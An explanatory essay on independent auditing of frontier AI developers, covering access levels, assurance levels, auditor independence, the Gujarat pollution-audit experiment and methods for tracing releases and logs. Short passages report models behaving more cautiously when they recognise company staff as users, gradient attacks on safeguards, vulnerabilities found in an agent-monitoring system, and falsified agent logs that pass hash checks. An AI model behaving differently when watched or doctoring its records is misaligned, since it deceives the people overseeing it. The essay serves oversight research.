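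"Configuration drift" is a change in a system's settings after the test. Suppose the auditor tests the triage product in March with a filter that sends every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse. In April the company loosens the filter because nurses complain about false alarms. The model is the same, but the March error rate no longer describes the product. A frontier system has many more such settings, including its standing instructions, the tools it can use, and the rules for routing requests to different models. The auditor needs to record the settings, check that they match those in daily use, and state which changes would invalidate the result.

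Safe parts can also combine unsafely. The hospital might connect a translation tool to the triage model. The tool passes its test because it conveys the general meaning of what patients say, and the model passes because doctors wrote its test cases in precise terms. Together they fail a patient whose "crushing pain" reaches the model as "discomfort". Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat but can still enable harm inside an agent that chains many steps together. Testing parts separately can also overstate risk, since strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities at low risk. The auditor therefore has to test the assembled system on whole tasks.

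The last error is to audit the security of a company's public service but not that of its model's weights, the numerical parameters that the model acquires in training. A company may require passwords on its public service, limit the rate of requests and watch for abuse, while dozens of researchers can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server. The company would do well in an audit of the public service, but a thief who had the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

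### Access to the model

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see only its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box access yields concrete evidence about the specific system, can be used however the system works internally, and lets the auditor try new cases instead of relying on old records. The hospital's auditor could run all 300 heart-attack cases this way.

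Failures found through black-box tests are hard to dispute, but finding none is weaker evidence that a system is safe, especially when the concern is deliberate misuse. The upper limits on failure rates in the previous section assume that test cases resemble ordinary use, whereas an attacker looks for unusual cases that cause failures.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* held that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. Later evidence weakens that claim. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment published in August 2026 by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company employee. Some older models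 revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. If a model recognises an auditor, the results may therefore not show how it behaves with other users.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer. If the triage model rated a stroke patient "urgent" by 51% to 49%, the output alone would look like a clear success, but the probabilities would show how close the model came to failing. The term has no sharp boundary, and Brundage and colleagues put such probabilities in their lowest level of audit, alongside black-box access.

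White-box access opens the model's inner workings to the auditor, including its weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it allows much more scrutiny, for three reasons:

- The auditor can mount stronger attacks. Gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, help the auditor search for inputs that defeat a safeguard instead of guessing.
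- The auditor can study how the model arrives at an answer, which may show that it relies on something irrelevant, such as which ward typed up the notes.
- The auditor can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. This can help show whether a model that refuses a task is unable to do it or has only learnt to decline.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a minimum level of access may still not be enough. For the hospital, black-box tests on well-chosen cases would probably answer most questions about the model itself. For a frontier model that might help somebody build a weapon, the auditor needs to know the worst it can do, which requires at least access to a version with its safeguards switched off.

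### Records and staff

Even with the weights, an auditor may not know how the company made the model or how it decides whether to release it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to such information, including code, training data, documentation and internal test results. In the hospital example, the auditor might find that the training data included the same 300 cases planned for the test, which would make a perfect score worthless.

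Companies can also be more candid in internal documents than in public ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor could not have learnt about Anthropic's doubts over its estimate by querying the models.

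An auditor can sometimes reject a company's argument by reading it closely. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. An auditor is much less able to confirm a good argument from documents alone, because a well-written report can still contain false figures.

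Records are of little use to an auditor who can't find the right ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff can point to the document that matters and say whether anyone follows the procedure in it. But staff can misremember, and a manager who picks the interviewees can pick loyal ones. It is safer for the auditor to choose whom to interview and check their answers against the logs.

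### Protecting confidential material

Much of this material is valuable to competitors, and some of it could help criminals. Brundage and colleagues list ordinary precautions from other fields. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, sign confidentiality agreements, and divide the most sensitive material so that no one person sees all of it. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members read the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

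Auditors also need to keep their test cases secret, because if the triage company sees them, it can train the next version on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests. Such an environment is hard to provide on a monitored company laptop.

Secure enclaves might satisfy both auditors and companies. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner, so an auditor could test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the tests. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models outside commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs could also help by letting a company prove a statement about its system, for instance that it is still running the model the auditor examined, without disclosing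 anything else. These proofs still need too much computing power to be practical at scale. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a meeting in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

The contract matters as much as the technology, and it should specify what the auditor may examine, how the auditor can widen the scope after finding something suspicious, and who will quickly settle disputes about access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if a supplier won't show its release records, the auditor should not give it the benefit of the doubt about what they contain.

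### The four AI Assurance Levels

Scope and access together limit how confident an auditor can be. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the company isn't lying. A level 3 audit should expose most concealment, and a level 4 audit should hold up even if the company is rich and determined to cheat, as in the verification of arms control treaties.

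| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What remains unverified | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with its written reasoning and output probabilities; a few internal documents; key staff | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review | Whether practice matches the documents; abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
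| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the one in use; comparing decisions with policy | Areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
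| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full computing records; any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring; research into the models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites at short notice | Hardware checks; several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

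The wording of an audit's conclusion should reflect the audit's level. A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure for this product.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a company might count as leading if, at some point in the past year, it had a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. They judge levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

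The main obstacle to the higher levels is establishing that nothing has been left out. An auditor can confirm that a safety test took place by reading the results, but no document can prove that a company has no secret model. Somebody can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safeguard by changing one setting. Proposed remedies include accounting for all of a company's computing power, which limits how large a hidden training run could be, and paying employees who report omissions.

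### Pilots since January 2026

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR read unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

Later pilots gave auditors deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Examining internal models helps with portfolio blindness, although the assessment window was only a month.

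METR then spent 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The assessment comes close to level 2 in its length and mix of evidence, but it addressed a single question, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could use that evidence to reach its conclusions, but outside readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

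Some companies have since begun to let evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

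Brundage and colleagues regard embedded auditors as a low-technology way to provide the continuous monitoring that level 3 requires, and point to similar arrangements at large banks and American nuclear plants. But embedding auditors is not enough for a level 3 audit, which also requires white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything. "Employee-like" access also has no settled meaning, because employees' access varies with their jobs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see.

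### Cost and security objections

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading developer. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for embedded evaluation. Staff time is probably scarcer than money, because the people who can explain a training run are usually working on the next one.

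The cost objection is much stronger for small companies. A million-dollar audit could easily exceed the value of the hospital's contract with its supplier. Brundage and colleagues accept that lower levels make sense where a mistaken audit would do less harm. They also acknowledge that if only careful developers pay for audits, their rivals gain a cost advantage. That is a reason to ask the same of all direct competitors, but not to ask as much of a triage company as of a frontier developer.

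Security is a harder problem, because every additional person with access to the weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them, and an auditor with several clients might carry secrets from one to another. Export controls can also restrict which foreign nationals may see certain information. In reply, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

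That reply is convincing for records and interviews, because an auditor can read a decision log on the company's premises and leave without a copy. It is less convincing for the weights of the most capable models, because they are worth far more to a thief than a set of accounts and enclaves for them are still unproven. Auditors can run white-box tests on the company's own machines without holding the weights, but the company may be able to watch the tests. As a workable compromise, auditors can run the tests that must stay secret through a black-box connection the company agrees not to record, and limit on-site white-box work to methods that still work when the company knows about them.

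## Choosing an independent and competent auditor

An auditor with wide access can still understate its findings, even without a bribe, if it depends on the company it audits for income. Suppose the company behind the triage model hires a small testing firm and provides half of the firm's income. The firm finds that the model misses strokes in patients who arrive at night. It can report the failure and risk losing its largest client, or call it "an area for improvement" and probably get next year's contract.

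### How auditors lose their independence

Audited companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the audit's result, but that the auditor may still expect future work to depend on it. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Auditors of frontier AI have so few possible clients that they may need a higher limit. Unpaid evaluators face a similar pressure, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse them access to its next model.

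The problem is worse when the auditor also sells other services to the client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party AI audits, cites research showing that auditors who hope to sell such services are more likely to favour the client. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the case of a firm that helped design the safeguards it later examines. This conflict is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain from strict rules about who may do this work. The usual remedies are to restrict consulting for audit clients and to make auditors disclose every other tie.

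A company can also influence the questions an auditor asks. Pymetrics, which made hiring software, helped frame the questions for the "cooperative audit" it underwent. Standard contract terms can prevent this by letting the auditor choose the methods. They also make it harder for a company to shop around for an undemanding auditor, which is easy while most AI assessments are done under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published its first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bans payment that depends on results.

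Contracts also govern what the auditor may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a developer remove sensitive information, narrowly defined, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Some redaction is hard to avoid, for instance when a report describes a security hole the company hasn't fixed, so readers need the auditor's statement about what is missing.

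Staff move between auditors and developers, and an auditor who hopes for a job at the audited company has a reason to be lenient. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AI companies often lure away the few people qualified to audit them. A mandatory cooling-off period between such jobs reduces this temptation but also shrinks a small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit led by someone else. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

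Friendship can make auditors less independent, just as money can. Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will get a desk, enjoy Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people they like. Rotating auditors regularly limits this, but each newcomer needs time to learn how the company works. Replacing one or two members of a team at a time would probably lose less knowledge than replacing the whole audit firm.

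Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt and the weakest. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, for example, commits the research group to disclosing industry sponsorship and states that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. Readers can take the investments into account, but Epoch AI still has a stake in the industry it studies.

### Who pays for evaluations of frontier models

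*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to identify which organisations ran the cited evaluations and who funded those organisations. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly two external evaluations per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate.

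A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the disclosed funding for evaluators, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Philanthropic funding does not make evaluators depend directly on developers, but several evaluators could shrink at once if one large donor changed its priorities. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it does not measure whether evaluators go easier on developers that fund them. Finding that out requires a second, independent measurement of whatever the evaluator measured.

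### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers obtained such measurements for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, required audit teams to be recertified every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

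The plants still chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so presumably some auditors reported readings they hadn't taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system ran for two years and made four changes:

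- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same spot and without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

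Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the honesty of the two sets of reports. Particulates in the table are fine particles in smoke, and a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
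| The same, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: auditors' share minus the share in repeat checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while repeat checks found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

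Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. It came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% over. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

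Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not separate the effects of each. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the effect could fade if the checkers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300.

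### What carries over to AI

Paying auditors centrally is the easiest measure to apply to AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would help start it. Such a fund would do little to make auditors independent if the companies still chose them or could influence its grants.

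Regulators, insurers and business customers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. According to Kahn, the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, has donated to AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular arrangement, but wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. For the triage model, several hospitals that would read the audit report could choose the auditor themselves and share the cost.

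Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, and each audit took about three days on site. There are only a few frontier developers and not many more qualified auditors, who may need months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about the client takes a lot of work. An outside body could choose a qualified auditor with no conflicts of interest and appoint it for, say, three years. The developer still could not dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

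A second auditor can check some AI tests by repeating them. In Gujarat, two teams measured the same pollutant with the same method. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI model, by contrast, may answer the same question differently each time. The second auditor therefore has to test the same version with the same settings and compare failure rates rather than single answers. Suppose the first auditor reports no failures in 300 heart-attack cases and the second finds nine in another 300 drawn from the same pool. If both had tested honestly, all nine failures would land in the second sample only about once in 500 times. A difference of one or two failures could easily be due to chance.

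The share of audits that are repeated would also have to rise. If each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8^10). An auditor with a single frontier client has only a 20% chance, so somebody would need to repeat key tests in most frontier audits.

Paying auditors for accuracy carries over least well to AI audits. It requires a second measurement that everyone accepts as close to the truth. Such a measurement exists for smoke, but not for whether a company's review board is effective. Auditors paid to agree with a checker on questions like this might guess what the checker will write instead of making their own judgement.

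Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that was willing to cut off a factory's electricity, but the people who read an AI auditor's report may not have that kind of power.

### The skills an audit team needs

An independent auditor must also be able to judge the evidence. For the triage model, the team would need a statistician to plan the tests, an emergency doctor to judge which mistakes matter, an engineer to read logs and check settings, and someone experienced in checking whether staff follow procedures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

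Chiodo goes further and argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles it lacks. That would be hard to do at a frontier developer. A more modest rule would require the audit report to list the kinds of work that nobody on the team was qualified to check.

Qualified people are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Charnock and colleagues describe two early embedded assessments that show how much a small team can do. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, staff from METR and Redwood Research had six days to investigate the Hugging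 Face incident and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The shortage is the main argument for consortia, in which several organisations share one audit. Brundage described to Kahn a "dream team" drawn from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that producing evidence, for instance by trying to break into a company's systems, takes very different skills from judging the company's overall case, and that there is little benefit in having one organisation do both. That seems right, provided those judging the case know enough to recognise a badly designed test.

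In a consortium, each member may assume that another has checked the difficult part. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. They also want to train academic researchers to enlarge the pool of auditors. Governments have started to help by providing shared guidance for third-party evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for example, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

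### Who audits the auditors

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord with large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality.

Accreditation would set a minimum standard for auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme that tests auditors' basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation too, as firms that certify management systems already can, and unaccredited specialists could still do limited technical work. But accreditation mainly shows that auditors know how to do the job. Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical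 standards and renew their certification, but many still filed false readings.

Public registers would let a buyer look up an auditor's affiliations and financial stakes. California's register of AI auditors is an early example of a public list. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public tracker that shows each developer's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Somebody would have to verify the entries, since an auditor with a conflict of interest has a reason to leave it out.

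The most ambitious proposal is a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal. An AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards subject to government approval, inspects audits, fines auditors and withdraws accreditation. To keep any one government or industry from controlling it, Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove board members, that funding come from varied sources, and that many seats go to people outside AI and auditing. Creating the body would require legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification.

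The American precedent did not solve the payment problem. In 2002, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement, and companies continued to hire their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

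Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but under the old system it had little way of telling which reports were false. An AI oversight body that only read audit files would have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the body could have a second auditor with the same access repeat some audits.

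## Checking the development team's work

An independent and competent auditor still has to establish what the development team did. For the triage model, the auditor starts with the version running on the ward and finds out how the company built, tested and approved it. Auditors call this fieldwork.

### The five stages of SMACTR

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a fieldwork procedure for a company's internal auditors. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues borrowed the idea of a design history file from medical device makers, who must keep one for each product.

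| Stage | What the auditor does | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarifies the system's intended use and who could be harmed | Ethical review and social impact assessment, drawing on the team's product requirements and stated principles |
| Mapping | Finds out who built what, reads existing records and interviews staff | Map of the people involved, map of the development process, interview notes, first draft of a failure analysis |
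| Artifact collection | Checks that every expected document exists | Checklist, plus the team's model cards (on each model's performance and intended use) and datasheets (on how each dataset was collected) |
| Testing | Tries to make the system fail | Results of adversarial tests, and a chart rating each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compares the results with the company's principles | Final failure analysis, plan for fixes agreed with the engineers, design history file, summary report |

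Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented projects. In the first, a photo booth takes a picture when a model detects a smile. The datasheet shows that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors might approve the product once the team has retrained the model on more varied faces. The second project is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A child could die if the tool misses a case, and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company might cancel the project after the audit.

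If documents are missing, SMACTR lets auditors write them or make the development team write them afterwards. That may help the next project, but a record written for the audit is weak evidence of what the team knew at release. An auditor who writes some of the documents is also checking their own work.

Later procedures put more weight on records made as the work happens. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that model cards and datasheets describe a system at one moment. They want a running audit trail that records decisions, such as approvals and waivers, as well as technical events. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from financial auditing between how well a safeguard is designed and whether it operates in practice.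 For example, a rule that an outside reviewer must approve each release may be well designed, but it isn't operating if the reviewer approves a release a week after it happens.

### Following one release

An auditor can check whether safeguards operated by tracing a single release from the original requirement to the product in use. The table shows such a trace for version 4.2 of the triage model.

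| Step | Records | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Dated limit on missed heart attacks | The team set the limit before it saw the test results |
| Data | Dataset version, sources and filtering log | No test patient also appears in the training data |
| Training | Code version, settings and run log | This run, on this dataset, produced the model file |
| Tests | Cases, raw outputs and the script that calculated the results | The outputs came from this model file and give the reported figure |
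| Approval | Name, date, version, conditions and waivers | Someone with authority approved this version before its release |
| Deployment | Model file and settings on the hospital's server | The hospital runs the version that the reviewer approved |

The auditor can check the last step with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly gives a different code. If the hash of the file on the hospital's server matches the hashes in the test report and the approval, both documents refer to that file. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, treats this match between what a company approved and what it deployed as essential to reliable records.

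An auditor who has matched the model file still needs to check how the company chose which version to ship. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that changing a threshold can change that choice, even if the training stays exactly the same. If the triage company doubled its limit on missed heart attacks the day before the release, every hash could still match, but the auditor would need to know who made that decision and why.

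Hashes also don't help when the product calls another company's model over the internet, because the auditor can't see the file. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the identifying codes that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. In 69,600 observations over two months, none of the six named models kept a stable enough configuration, including versions with a fixed date in their names. A changed code doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed, but it means an auditor can't rely on the name. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest cryptographic proof from the provider, and also testing the model from outside for changes in behaviour, for example by repeating a fixed set of questions.

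Even a complete audit trail may not show what caused a problem. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital AI assistant that drafts visit notes. Some months after its launch, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. The trail would show which version and templates the doctors were using and who had approved the wider rollout, but not whether the assistant caused the delays, so somebody would still have to read the patients' charts.

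### Sampling the changes

Tracing one release gives little evidence of whether the team usually follows its own rules, so the auditor also needs a sample. Suppose the triage team made 400 changes to its software in a year, each of which required a review by a second engineer, and 20 did not get one. The auditor picks 30 changes at random. The chance that the first one had its review is 380/400, the chance that the second did too is 379/399, and so on. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives a chance of about 0.20 that the auditor finds no missing reviews.

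| Changes sampled | Chance of missing every lapse if 20 of 400 skipped review | The same if 4 of 400 skipped review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 73% |
| 60 | 3.6% | 52% |
| 120 | Under 0.1% | 24% |

A random sample can easily miss rare lapses, though it is good at finding common ones. If a single unreviewed change could hurt a patient, the auditor should add the changes most likely to have skipped review, such as emergency fixes and anything from the last days before a release. If the records are in good order, a computer can match all 400 changes against the review log, which leaves the auditor time to read a sample of the reviews. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines of code 20 seconds after an engineer submits them can't have read them carefully.

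The auditor should also draw the sample of changes from the history of the code in use, then look for the review of each change. A sample drawn from the review log would miss any change that skipped review.

### Whether the records are true

All of this depends on accurate records. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters an old entry, an auditor can detect the change by recalculating the hashes.

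A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and writes the log. Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest, and the hash chain stayed intact every time. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

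Some gaps in logs arise without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had issued, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing.

Careful reading did not reliably detect altered logs when Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the log with a second record kept outside the harness worked far better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. However, the researchers had made these alterations themselves, and a company that controlled both records could falsify both. The hospital's computers could keep the second record by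 saving every ranking they receive from the triage model, and the auditor could then compare those rankings with the company's log.

### Repeating the team's tests

The auditor then repeats some of the team's tests, and should choose which ones. The easiest first step is to recalculate a reported figure from the saved outputs, which can expose arithmetic mistakes and dropped cases. Rerunning the same cases on the same version of the model shows whether the result came from that version. Testing the model on new cases shows whether it has merely learnt the old ones. Reading the run logs may also reveal that the team ran a test eight times and reported the best result.

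*ReproBridge* (2026), a project on reproducing machine-learning research, uses a similar check. An AI auditor traces each reported value to an output file, a record of the run and the script that produced it. If the evidence is incomplete, the result stays "uncertain" rather than invalid. An audit should be stricter and not count a figure towards a pass mark if nobody can trace it, although a missing trace doesn't prove that the system failed.

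### Testing models that act as agents

Repeating a test is only useful if the test measures the right thing, which is harder to ensure for agents. The triage model gives one ranking per patient, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, and its performance depends on its harness, its tools and how long it is allowed to keep trying.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators to start by stating the claim they want to test. To find out whether a model can do something, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably choose. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should include the strongest credible attack, with a budget that fits the attacker.

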